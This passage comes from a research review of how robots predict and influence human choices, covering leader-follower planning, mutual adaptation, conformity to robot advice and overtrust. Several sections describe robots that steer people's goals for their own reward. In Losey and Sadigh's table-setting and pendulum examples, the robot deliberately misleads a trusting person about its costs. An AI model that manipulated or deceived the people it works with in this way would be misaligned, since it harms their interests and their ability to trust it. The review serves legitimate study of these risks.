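Here q is the share of cases in which the prediction matched the initial intention, and s is the share of the remaining cases in which the person switched to the predicted option. In the example, this gives 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.3 = 0.767.

Nobody can work out from the log alone how often the software was right (q) and how often people switched to the arm's offer when the software was wrong (s). The recorded accuracy would also be 77% if the software had been right 77% of the time and nobody had switched, or if it had been right half the time and people had switched in 53% of the remaining cases. Engineers who try to raise the recorded accuracy could succeed by improving the predictions or by making the arm's offer harder to refuse.

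The log can also show the correct accuracy when the robot has changed many choices. Suppose that on 15% of the 200 products where the operator wanted A, they took B because the arm seemed to be steering them toward A, much like the participant who avoided the middle bin. That changes another 30 choices, and the recorded accuracy falls back to 67%, which is the software's true accuracy in predicting initial intentions, even though the arm has changed 60 of the 300 choices.

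A robot that learns from the original log will go wrong in at least two ways. It may use the 77% share of A choices as its starting probability for the next shift, instead of 0.67. If the arm moves whenever the probability that the operator wants a part exceeds 0.75, it will now set off for A before the operator has moved, without waiting for signs that the operator wants B. The software may also misinterpret the operator's movements. On some of the 30 products where the operator switched to A, their hand had probably started towards B. The software labels those movements as reaches for A, so it will treat the next reach towards B as weaker evidence for B than it is.

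If the operator's initial intentions stay the same and the arm keeps fetching A, the recorded accuracy remains at 77% however long the robot runs. It rises if switching becomes a habit. For example, if every switch to A made the operator intend A from the start on the corresponding product in the next batch, the recorded accuracy would go from 77% to 84% and then 89% over the next two batches. The robot would seem to be getting better at reading the operator, but the increase would come from the change in the operator's initial intentions. Newman and colleagues warn that anticipatory models "may end up changing the very behaviors they are intended to anticipate".

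One remedy is to score predictions only when the robot did not act on them. The 44% figure for gaze comes from a round in which the arm stayed still until the person had chosen. At the bench, the software could make its prediction as usual but keep the arm still for a random tenth of the products, which would delay the operator by a few seconds each time. If the recorded accuracy were 67% on those products and 77% on the rest, the difference would estimate the arm's net influence. This would still miss any influence if operators followed the arm about as often as they avoided it, because the two effects would cancel out and accuracy would be 67% whether or not the arm moved. To detect that, researchers would also need a record of which way the operator's hand was moving before the arm did.

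## How robots plan to change what people do

The arm in the sweets experiment moved towards a bin based on a prediction, but its software did not model how the person would react. Planning software can include that reaction. Sagheb and colleagues divide the usual method into two parts: a human model, which predicts the person's response to each possible sequence of robot actions, and an optimiser, which selects the sequence with the highest reward for the robot given that response.

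### Influence without an instruction to influence

Nothing in this method tells the robot to influence anyone, but influence can still result. Suppose that an operator and an arm can assemble a product in order A or order B, and that the parts fit only if both use the same order. The arm works faster in order A, while order B spares the operator some awkward reaches. They score as follows:

| | Operator uses A | Operator uses B |
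|---|---|---|
| Arm uses A | Robot 10, operator 6 | Both 0 |
| Arm uses B | Both 0 | Robot 7, operator 8 |

Suppose also that the software estimates a 0.8 probability that the operator intends to use B. In the simplest kind of human model, the operator sticks to their original intention whatever the arm does. Preparing for A then has an expected score of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and preparing for B has 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so the arm prepares for B. If the human model instead predicts that the operator will adopt whichever order the arm starts, preparing for A scores 10 and preparing for B scores 7. With the same reward function, the arm now prepares for A, even though the operator probably intended B.

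*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes several robots that plan to change what people do. Autonomous cars that treat other drivers as moving obstacles plan to stay out of their way, and may never merge onto a highway. A car with a model of how drivers respond sometimes merged in front of a driver because its model predicted that the driver would slow down. At an intersection where the car got a higher reward if the human went first, it started to back up, which made it safer for the human to go. The car produced these manoeuvres by optimising its reward. In a driving simulator, this car got a significantly higher reward from people's responses than a car that treated them as obstacles did.

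The same method can make a task more comfortable for the person. In one handover task that Dragan describes, the robot modeled people as taking an object in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist an arm to put it down. The robot therefore held the object so that the most comfortable grasp was also a good one for putting it down.

These cases differ in whose reward the robot maximises. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) starts with robots that adopt the person's reward function and so follow that person's preferences. It then argues that a robot may have information the person lacks, and could act as an "equal partner" that guides the person to a better way of doing the task. Such a robot maximises its own reward function. One of the paper's robots can fail on purpose so that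 the person learns something about the task. But the optimiser works the same way whether or not the robot's reward function reflects better information.

### The leader-follower game

The scores in the table also define a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which one party commits to an action and the other responds. The leader chooses by predicting the response to each action. If the arm commits to A, the operator can score 6 by using A or 0 by using B, and so uses A. If the arm commits to B, the operator uses B. The arm would score 10 in the first case and 7 in the second, so it commits to A. The operator then scores 6 instead of the 8 it would score if both used B. If the operator could commit first, the same reasoning would lead both of them to use B.

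The operator can see what the arm is doing and correctly concludes that A is now the better choice, so nobody has deceived them. Their intention changes because the arm's commitment has changed what would happen under B. The scores total 16 under A and 15 under B, but the higher total doesn't make A better for the team, because a point for the robot may not be worth as much as a point for the operator.

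The arm's advantage depends on its commitment to A. If the operator ignored the arm and started on B, the arm would score 7 by switching to B and 0 by continuing with A, so an operator who knew that the arm could replan might simply start on B and wait. Many models of human behavior exclude this possibility. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), which also makes the car account for the inconvenience it causes, assumes that the human driver responds to the car without trying to influence it. Real drivers are less accommodating. In a driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, the car's influence on people faded as they got used to it.

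Commitment is also risky if the operator may not follow. Suppose the operator intends to use B, the arm cannot change course once it has started on A, and the operator switches to A with probability α. The robot's expected score from committing to A is 10α, which exceeds the 7 it would get from B only if α is above 0.7. At α = 0.8, the robot gains one point on average by committing to A, but the operator's expected score falls from 8 to 4.8 because one attempt in five ends in a mismatch.

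Even when a person and a robot have the same reward, a robot that sticks to its plan can slow the work. Dragan reports an online study in which 234 people worked with a robot to visit a set of points by the shortest route. In one condition, the robot planned a route for both of them and followed its own part regardless of what the person did, so people with other plans had to adapt. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot made a new plan after each point the person reached.

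A follower who doesn't know the robot's scores is in a weaker position. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a person and a robot setting a table over two turns. Each gets a point for every plate on the table but loses points for carrying plates, and carrying is slightly easier for the robot. If the person knows this, the robot carries two plates on each turn and scores 2.4, while the person carries none and scores 4. If the person doesn't know this and trusts that the robot isn't trying to influence them, the robot does better by bringing only one plate. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more. The robot's score rises to 2.8, the person's falls to 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

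Suspicion only partly protects the person. In Losey and Sadigh's calculations, someone who understood that the robot might be trying to mislead them still carried the two plates if they started with no idea how hard carrying was for the robot. They refused only if they were fairly sure from the start that carrying was easy for it. The planning method is the same one that left the operator at the bench with true beliefs, but here it leaves the person with a false one. Losey and Sadigh suggest that this behaviour could be useful in assistive robots, because people can come to rely on them too much.

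### Learning a partner's hidden strategy

In these examples the robot has a model of the person from the start. *RILI* ("Robustly Influencing Latent Intent"; Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) describes a robot that learns one over repeated encounters. The robot slides four coloured blocks across a table, and a person stacks them into a tower. The robot is rewarded for a particular order of blocks, which the person doesn't know. RILI treats the tower the person decides to build as a hidden strategy, which may change between encounters according to a hidden rule. If the rule is "put the closest block at the bottom", the robot can get the rewarded tower by choosing how far to push each block.

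The robot cannot observe the strategy or the rule, so it works from its own records. A neural network called an encoder compresses the robot's positions, actions and rewards from the last few encounters into a short list of numbers that represents the partner's next strategy. Another network, the decoder, combines this list with the robot's movements to predict the robot's rewards. Training adjusts both networks to make this prediction more accurate, so the numbers need not correspond to anything the person would recognise as a plan.

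The robot also learns, by trial and error, a policy that uses these numbers to choose its movements. The policy maximises reward over many encounters, so the robot can learn to end one encounter in a way that leads the partner to a more useful strategy in the next. Relearning all this for every new partner could take thousands of encounters, so with someone new, RILI keeps the policy and retrains only the two networks. It samples movements it learned with earlier partners, predicts the reward each would earn with the new one, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward.

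Parekh and colleagues tested RILI with 18 people, who each built 35 towers with a robot arm that had trained on simulated partners. Over the last five towers, RILI earned significantly more reward than an earlier method that assumes the partner's rule never changes. The earlier method often left all the blocks at a similar distance, so people stacked them more or less at random. (The statistical test seems to have treated the towers as independent results, although they came from only 18 people, so the reported p-value of less than 0.001 is probably too low.)

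The researchers had worried that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they told some participants to build from the top down, some from the middle out and some from the ends in. RILI learned to work with all three groups, including the last, whose rule was not used in training. The study shows that a robot can discover how someone responds and use that. But because the participants were following assigned rules and had no particular tower in mind, it doesn't show that the robot could lead people away from a tower they wanted to build. The participants also kept roughly to their rules while their towers changed, much like the operator who always takes the nearest part.

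### Leading the adaptable and following the stubborn

People also differ in how willing they are to go along with a robot. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) represents this willingness as a number, α, called adaptability. In the model, if a person is steering a robot arm towards one goal and the arm is clearly moving towards another, the person switches to the arm's goal with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. The model therefore drops Javdani and colleagues' assumption that the robot's help does not change the person's goal.

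The robot has to estimate the person's goal and α together. To simplify, suppose the goal is obvious and the robot treats 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely values of α, for an average of 0.5. The arm moves right while the person pushes the joystick left. If the person keeps pushing left, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, and the average drops to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. If the person had switched to the right at the first opportunity, the average would have risen to 0.75.

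The reward function determines how long the robot insists on the better goal. In the experiment, the robot scored 11 for reaching the goal the researchers had marked as better and 10 for reaching the other. It lost up to 0.32 for each step on which it appeared to disagree with the person, so three steps of open disagreement could subtract 0.96, nearly the whole one-point advantage of the better goal. Without this penalty, the robot would have no reason to give way, because it can reach either goal while ignoring the joystick. The problem doesn't arise when a person and a robot carry a table together, since the table doesn't move if they pull in opposite directions.

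The robot can recognise that a person is stubborn too late to give way. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the arm first moving straight ahead, towards both goals, to see whether the person's inputs change. In simulations, some completely stubborn users who also moved straight ahead at first ended up at the robot's goal. By the time the software recognised that they were stubborn, the arm was already close to that goal, so it continued.

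In the experiment, 51 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to two bottles on a table. They said which bottle they wanted the arm to pick up first, and the researchers then marked the other one as better. For one group, the arm always went to the other bottle, whatever the person did. For another, it always helped with the person's choice. For the third, it used the mutual-adaptation method. Everyone did the task three times.

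With mutual adaptation, 12 of 16 people switched to the robot's bottle in at least one trial, and 9 of the 16 did so in the last trial. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot always helped changed their choice. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance, and only one person who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. This is firmer evidence that a robot can change someone's goal than the sweets or bookshelf experiments provide, because people had stated their choice beforehand and there was a comparison group. However, the researchers had told both groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, which may have made going along with the robot seem sensible.

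Nikolaidis and colleagues also report that teams performed significantly better with mutual adaptation than with a robot that always helped. The robot that ignored people performed best. But the researchers measured performance in points, giving a team 11 if the arm reached the "better" bottle and 10 if it reached the other. This scoring imitated a situation in which one bottle is heavier or harder to grasp, and the researchers chose the "better" bottle only after hearing which one the person wanted. The result therefore shows that more people ended up at the robot's bottle, not that they cleared the table better.

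People rated their trust in the mutually adapting robot at 3.94 on average on a five-point scale, significantly higher than the ratings for the robot that ignored its users. The robot that always helped scored highest, but not significantly higher than the adapting one. Each of those groups had only 16 or 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

### Courtesy for the decided, influence for the undecided

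In mutual adaptation, a robot finds out how stubborn people are by disagreeing with them. The planner in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead tries to lead only people who seem undecided. It is designed for tasks in which a person and a robot each go to one of several goals. The planner first infers which goal the person had in mind before they considered the robot, then predicts which one they will choose once they see where the robot is going. It treats a goal as more likely if it is close to the person, far from the robot's own goal, or the one the person was already heading for.

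If the person's movements fit one of the goals well, the planner chooses the robot goal that makes the person most likely to keep theirs. If the movements fit none of the goals well, the planner treats the person as undecided and chooses the robot's goal so that the person's predicted response keeps the total distance both have to travel as short as possible. At the bench, the arm would leave part B to an operator who was reaching steadily for it, but if the operator's hand hovered between the trays, the arm's choice might determine which part the operator took.

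An operator's movements can fit the software's list of goals badly for reasons other than indecision. The operator might be reaching around a cable or heading for something that isn't on the list. Pandya and colleagues assume that the human and the robot both know all the possible goals, which makes indecision the most likely explanation in their task.

The researchers tested the planner in a computer game in which people steered a character by moving their hands and collected diamonds alongside a virtual robot. The analysis covered 21 people, who each played with three robots. The naive robot went to the nearest diamond without considering the person. The reactive robot went to the nearest diamond that the person did not seem to want, and the proactive robot used the new planner.

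| Robot | Diamonds per team | Average hesitation | "I often changed" my choice because of the robot (1–5) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 18.9 | 0.95 s | 3.7 | 19% |
| Reactive | 15.2 | 1.2 s | 1.7 | 33% |
| Proactive | 17.1 | 0.87 s | 2.7 | 47% |

People reported that the robot with no human model changed their choices the most, and its teams also collected the most diamonds. Much like the arm that commits to order A, it let people see at once where it was going, so they could pick another diamond. A robot can therefore lead people without planning to, by being predictable and never giving way. Few people ranked the robot with no human model first, though, and nearly half preferred the proactive robot. Pandya and colleagues point out that they could not measure changes of intention directly, so the evidence that people changed their goals comes from the questionnaire.

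### Steering people to reveal their goals

All these planners work better if they know the person's goal, and people's movements may not reveal it for some time. One remedy is to provoke a reaction. Dragan describes an autonomous car that includes information in its score for each plan:

score = expected reward + λ × expected reduction in uncertainty about the driver

The weight λ determines how much reward the car will give up to learn something. With this formula, a car would nudge towards another driver's lane to find out whether the driver is paying attention, since an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would carry on. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a car that provokes reactions to improve its model of a driver and then also uses that model to influence the driver.

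The cooking robot designed by Ghose and colleagues gathers information while helping with the meal, by steering the cook towards critical decision points, where the next action gives the dish away. To find these points, the software holds a collection of sensible ways to pursue each goal and averages them to get the probability of each possible next action. It then calculates:

disagreement = the sum, over every pair of goals, of the distance between their predicted next actions

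Suppose the cook could be making a salad, a stew or a smoothie. The distance between two predictions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If the cook would fetch kale next in all three cases, the disagreement is 0 and the robot would learn nothing by watching. Once the kale is on the counter, it goes into a bowl for the salad, a pan for the stew and a blender for the smoothie. Each of the three pairs of predictions now has a distance of 1, so the disagreement is 3. A situation counts as a critical decision point if the disagreement is above a threshold the designer chooses.

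To reach such a point, the planner imagines the robot and the cook taking turns. It looks four turns ahead and considers the five likeliest actions at each turn, which gives up to 625 sequences. Each sequence has a cost:

cost = 1 × task cost + 10 × informativeness cost

The task cost is meant to be low for general actions, such as collecting water, which are useful in many recipes. The informativeness cost is low if the sequence would greatly change the robot's belief about the recipe. The robot takes the first action in the sequence with the lowest total cost, watches what the cook does and plans again. Ghose and colleagues found the weights of 1 and 10 by experiment. The two costs may be on different scales, so the weights don't mean that information matters ten times as much as progress.

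General actions are useful even if the robot has guessed the wrong recipe. When the robot takes them, it also leaves fewer for the cook, which Ghose and colleagues describe as "effectively pushing" people towards specific ones. If the robot has already fetched everything that a salad and a stew have in common, the cook has to do something that reveals which dish they are making. The rules of the task strengthen this push, because the cook and the robot must take turns without waiting or repeating an action, whereas a cook in an ordinary kitchen could delay the choice.

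In simulation, the robot worked with simulated cooks on 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average without mistakes. It usually made its last wrong guess about the recipe around halfway through. The robot's method added an average of 0.70 steps. A method that concentrates on gaining information added 7.02, a version that ignores earlier actions when looking for decision points added 9.46, and one that infers the goal without steering the cook towards decision points added 11.0. Conditions were close to ideal, because the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the software had learned to recognise recipes from 10,000 action sequences for each of the same 30 dishes.

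The physical trials were two demonstrations in which a researcher played the cook. A robot arm handled artificial ingredients, with coloured beads in place of liquids, and the cook described each action aloud so that the robot did not have to recognise it by sight. The new method took one extra step to make a kale and tomato smoothie, while the other three methods took seven to ten. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it took three extra steps after the robot fetched strawberries and blueberries that the recipe did not need, while the others took eight to ten. The demonstrations show that the planner can run on a real robot, but a researcher who knows the method may not react to it as other cooks would.

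### Whether the goal stays the same

Ghose and colleagues assume that the cook's goal stays fixed. Neither set of trials tests this assumption, because the researchers gave the simulated cooks fixed goals and followed predetermined recipes themselves. A real cook might switch dishes because of something the robot did.

Some people would probably switch. Most participants who worked with the mutually adapting arm changed bottles at least once, even though they had already said which one they wanted. A cook who hadn't decided whether to put fruit in the parfait might well use the strawberries the robot had just fetched.

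The steering also makes people decide sooner. A cook can have what Bratman calls a partial plan, fetching kale, tomatoes and onions before choosing between a salad and a stew. If the robot does much of the preparation common to both dishes, the cook has to choose earlier. The planner doesn't favour either dish, but a cook who would have chosen the stew after a few more minutes' thought may choose the salad when the decision comes early. A cook who had settled on the stew from the start would probably still make it, with only the order of the steps changed.

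A robot that acts on early guesses could change more goals than one that steers the cook in this way. In the smoothie demonstration, one of the other methods led the robot to pour tomato into the pan, which might have tempted an undecided cook to make something else. General actions keep more dishes possible, which is a reason to expect Ghose and colleagues' robot to disturb people's goals less than the robots they compared it with. However, the researchers leave goals that change during a task to future work.

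Even if the goal stays the same, the person may not benefit from revealing it. Ghose and colleagues also used critical decision points in a game of hide-and-seek. The seeker robot shows itself so that the hider flees towards a place where different hiding plans lead in different directions. The robot then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. The hider continues towards the original hiding place, and the robot uses what it has learned to catch them on the way.

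## Robot advice, social pressure and trust

Robots can also influence people by telling them what to do. Suppose a new version of the product at the bench must be assembled in a particular order. The operator thinks B comes first, but the robot arm recommends A through its speaker.

The operator might switch because the recommendation seems informative, perhaps because the arm's software has a newer drawing. The operator might also still think B comes first but dislike being alone in that view, especially if a second robot agrees with the arm. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, calls the first informational conformity and the second normative conformity. A third possibility is that the operator defers to the machine without weighing the recommendation at all. Deference and informational conformity both involve trust, but the trust depends on evidence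 about the robot only in informational conformity.

These motives predict different behaviour:

| Why the operator switches | If no robot or colleague can see the choice | If the operator knows the order well | If the robot has just made a similar mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice seems informative | Still switches | Switches less | Switches less |
| To fit in | Switches less | May still switch | May still switch |
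| Deference to the machine | Still switches | May still switch | Still switches |

People can have several motives at once, and most experiments vary only one of these conditions.

### The same advice from a person, a robot and a computer

*Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) compared advisers whose advice was equally good. Its 75 participants watched two dots flash on a line and tapped a third point to reproduce the distance between them. They then saw a partner's estimate and chose a final position anywhere between their own estimate and the partner's. They repeated this 66 times without learning how accurate anyone was. A third of them believed the partner was another participant, a third a humanoid robot called iCub, and a third a computer. In fact, the same algorithm produced all the partners' estimates.

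The researchers measured influence as a fraction:

influence = distance moved towards the partner's estimate / distance between the two estimates

A value of 0 means the person kept their own estimate, and 1 means they adopted the partner's. The average was 0.35 with the robot, significantly higher than the 0.26 with the computer and the 0.23 with the supposed human. The gap was widest at the start, when people had seen almost none of the partner's answers, so it probably came from their expectations. But people in the robot group had met iCub beforehand, when it greeted them and followed their faces with its gaze. The other groups had not met their partners, which may explain part of the difference.

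People who rated the robot or computer as more accurate relative to themselves followed it more. This pattern did not appear with the supposed human. Zonca and colleagues conclude that people treated the machines as sources of information, while social norms also affected how they treated a person.

The robot's extra influence was not overtrust. The partner's estimates were off by about 10% on average and the participants' own by about 20%. If the errors were independent and unbiased, the best way to combine the estimates would give the partner a weight of roughly

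(1/0.1²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.2²) = 100/125 = 0.8

Even the robot group gave its partner less than half that weight. People had no feedback to correct them and, on average, rated themselves slightly more accurate than their partners.

### Groups of robots

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, participants matched lines by length. They were correct 99% of the time when alone, but when a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer, participants repeated it in 37% of rounds. Two early attempts to reproduce this with robots found no conformity. *Children conform, adults resist* (2018) also found that adults resisted a group of small humanoid robots, but children aged seven to nine conformed.

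Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that the line task was too easy. They had 30 participants play a game with three snowman-shaped toy robots. In each of 20 rounds, participants chose which of six drawings best matched a word such as "irony", and could then change their choice. In six rounds, all three robots chose a plausible drawing that differed from the participant's. Participants who saw the robots' first choices switched to the robots' drawing in 29% of these rounds, compared with 6% for those who could not see them.

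Most of the evidence from this game suggests informational conformity. Nobody switched in the one round where all the participants found the same drawing obvious. People who switched and turned out to be right switched again at the next opportunity 55% of the time, compared with 29% for those who turned out to be wrong. When asked why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. But people who reported feeling more pressure also switched more often, so some may have felt pressure without giving it as their reason. One participant sometimes went against the robots because of "feeling manipulated". *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, reported both normative and informational conformity in a later experiment with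 63 people.

A more recent experiment found a similar rate of switching. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people to choose between two words for each of a set of images, all selected so that both words fitted. Two robot heads then announced their choices. When both robots disagreed with the participant, the participant switched in 23% of trials (about 15 of 66). When only one disagreed, the rate was between 1% and 3%. The difference could be due to social pressure, but a participant who agrees with one robot is also in a two-to-one majority, which is a reason to keep the answer. The sample was small, and all the participants studied or worked in the building where the experiment took place.

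Together, these results suggest that groups of robots can sway adults when the answer is unclear, but have much less effect when it is obvious. *More Isn't Always Better* describes earlier research similarly and adds that normative conformity to robots is generally weaker but can increase when they look or behave more like people. Influence by design can therefore strengthen a robot's advice. At the bench, two robots recommending A would probably have more effect on a new operator than on one who has built the product a hundred times.

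### Robots that argue their case

The robots in these group experiments gave answers without arguing for them, but the robot in *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) gave arguments too. Forty Swedish secondary-school students each answered eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits, a subject they had covered in class. After each answer, a talking robot head gave its own answer with four arguments for it, and the student then gave a final answer. The researchers had programmed the robot to argue for the wrong answer on two of the easiest questions.

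Students initially disagreed with the robot 139 times and gave way in 117 of those cases (84%). On the two questions where the robot was wrong, they gave way in 34 of 45 disagreements (76%). The robot's wrong arguments were fairly sophisticated. In one, it began with a true statement about the resistance of two bulbs in parallel and drew a false conclusion about their brightness.

These rates are much higher than those in the group experiments, but students had only two possible answers, so anyone who began to doubt one had to choose the other. Also, no group read the same arguments without a robot, so the persuasion may have come mostly from the arguments.

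The robot's manner also affected how often students followed its advice. On four questions where the robot was right, the researchers varied its wording, speed of speech and facial expressions to make it seem more or less certain. Students followed it in 94% of disagreements when it seemed certain and 71% when it seemed uncertain. Confidence is useful information if it reflects accuracy, but the researchers had assigned the robot's confidence. Students who used language models more than average were more likely to accept the robot's wrong answers, but the researchers compared many traits, so this association could be due to chance.

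That robot used scripted arguments, but a robot connected to a language model can compose its own and answer objections. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*, tried this with 12 people and Pepper, a humanoid robot that used GPT-4 Turbo to generate its speech. Participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. Each time, Pepper argued for whatever they had given the least, and they could ask questions before dividing the total again. This method can detect a partial change of mind, which a choice between two options would miss.

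The pilot with Pepper had twelve participants, too few to reliably estimate how much the robot changed their choices. In interviews, they said they responded well to polite, reasoned suggestions but wanted arguments better suited to them. Pepper paused for about three seconds before each reply, could not listen while speaking, and used a language model that is now several generations old, so the pilot may understate how persuasive a talking robot could be today. *More Isn't Always Better* cites studies in which several AI personas that shared a participant's identity encouraged the participant to donate, but these personas were not robots.

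### Following a robot after it has failed

In the drawing game, a mistake by the robots made people less likely to follow them. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people followed a robot even after it had made a mistake. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a meeting room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the participants had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half it had just guided badly.

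The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Deference would fit the results, because the robot's earlier mistakes seemed to make no difference. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it, in which case they were deferring to the experimenters. Showing another group a cardboard arrow pointing to the same exit would help to separate these explanations. The sample was also small. Even if all 13 people who saw the robot fail followed it, the true share who would refuse could be as high as a fifth.

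Some people questioned the robot when it made mistakes during the emergency. But when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave by the safe way they had come in.

Later experiments also found signs that people defer to robots. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot directed people one way while an animated crowd went another. People followed the robot more often if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and participants were more likely to trust the robot's recommendation. Many were still likely to follow it when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether the robot's transparency was low or high.

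Trust can also come from behaviour that has little to do with competence. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students take turns with a robotic dog to search a field for cubes that helped to decode a message. A hidden researcher made the dog find useful cubes for some students and often fail for others. The dog also either followed the student attentively, celebrating successes with a "happy dance", or ignored what the student did. Students trusted the attentive dog that searched badly about as much as the dogs that searched well, but they trusted the inattentive dog that searched badly considerably less. Following someone around is weak evidence of an ability to find cubes, so a friendly but unreliable robot could gain more trust than it deserves.

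Participants in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) rated a robot's planning and grasping failures as significantly more severe than its freezing.

### Reading too much into what a robot does

A robot can exploit trust without saying anything. In Losey and Sadigh's table-setting example, the robot brings a single plate to make carrying look hard. Each plate earns the robot one point, but carrying u plates on one turn subtracts θu² points, so one plate earns a net 1 − θ points and two earn 2 − 4θ. A robot that was not trying to influence anyone would bring two plates if θ were below 1/3, and one if θ were between 1/3 and 1.

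The true value of θ is 0.2, so this robot would normally bring two plates. But a trusting person who sees one plate concludes that θ is between 1/3 and 1. If they started by treating every value from 0 to 1.5 as equally likely, their average estimate is now 2/3, more than three times the true value. A suspicious person considers that the robot may be bringing fewer plates than it normally would, but their average estimate is still 4/7.

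Losey and Sadigh compare four models of the human partner. A conservative robot acts as if the person already knew the robot's costs. An optimistic robot assumes it can make the person believe its costs are whatever it likes. The other two models describe a trusting person and a suspicious person, and game theorists would call the suspicious person rational.

| Human model | Plates carried by robot / person | Robot's score | Person's score |
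|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 4 / 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0 / 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational, very unsure of θ | 1 / 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, fairly sure θ is low | 4 / 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, with either starting belief | 1 / 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

If people are fairly sure that θ is low, the robot loses its advantage over a suspicious person, but a trusting person still raises their estimate of θ to 0.43 and carries the plates.

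The advantage can also disappear if the person doesn't learn from the robot's actions. Losey and Sadigh simulated a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal. The robot that modelled the person as trusting began by pulling the table the wrong way. Simulated people who learned from its actions concluded that it placed a high value on saving effort, so they pushed harder. Both sides did better than when the robot used the conservative or optimistic model, so this kind of influence does not always leave the person worse off. But when simulated people never revised their beliefs, the robot could do worse than with either alternative, because pulling the table back had not made them push harder.

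Ten people then used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum together with a virtual robot. When the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at first, people did more of the work, but the pendulum spent less time upright. They were also less inclined to believe that the robot wanted it upright, rating this at 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for a robot that always helped. Keeping the pendulum upright was in fact one of the robot's goals, but it also gained reward when people did more of the work. The false belief may not have caused the extra effort, since balancing a pendulum takes more work after something knocks it over. The robot also followed a simple rule inspired by the trusting model, so the study did not test whether the planning method itself can mislead real people.

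### Justified reliance and overtrust at the bench

Most of the evidence on advice comes from quizzes, games and estimation tasks in which people built nothing. The pendulum task and the search with the robotic dog were collaborative, but those experiments measured effort and trust. *The Robot in the Room* (Fu, Abawi and Wermter, 2023) also used a collaborative task. Pairs of people fitted objects into a shape sorter while a robot gave instructions and watched. They finished in about 39 seconds when the robot started with a happy face and 54 seconds when it started with a neutral one. None of the three experiments measured whether a robot's advice made someone give up an intention about how to do the work.

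Whether an operator should follow a robot arm's advice on assembly order without checking it depends on how often the advice is wrong and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose that checking the order on a drawing takes 10 seconds and always reveals a mistake, while using the wrong order requires 300 seconds of rework. Following the advice unchecked saves time on average if the arm's error rate is below 10/300, or about 3.3%.

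In a case of justified reliance, the arm has scanned the product's barcode and recommends taking A first. Checks made independently of the arm's own log have found such recommendations wrong for one product in a hundred. The expected time lost by not checking is 3 seconds, so the operator reasonably takes A first. This reliance is justified even for the occasional product where B should have gone first.

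In one example of overtrust, the barcode scanner has failed and a warning light is on. The arm is still using the plan for the previous product, and its recommendations are wrong for one product in five. The expected loss from not checking has risen to 60 seconds. The operator sees the light and notices that A would cover the slot for B, but fits A anyway because the robot recommended it. The operator has trusted the robot too much, even if A turns out to be right this time.

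## Whether influence lasts as people adapt

Most of the experiments described so far gave people only a few encounters with a robot, but an operator may work beside the same robot arm for months. To study influence over repeated encounters, Sagheb and colleagues had people drive a simulated car near an autonomous one 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

The autonomous car planned as the leader in a leader-follower game. It earned reward for slowing drivers down, and drivers lost points for yielding. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter as an animation and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Ten other people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised on empty roads until they reached expert-level scores, so that any later gains would not simply reflect better driving.

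On the highway and at the intersection, online participants passed the autonomous car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first. The difference was not significant at the roundabout (p = 0.25), where people had rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. In all three settings, the ten people at the wheel got significantly further along the road in their last encounters than in their first.

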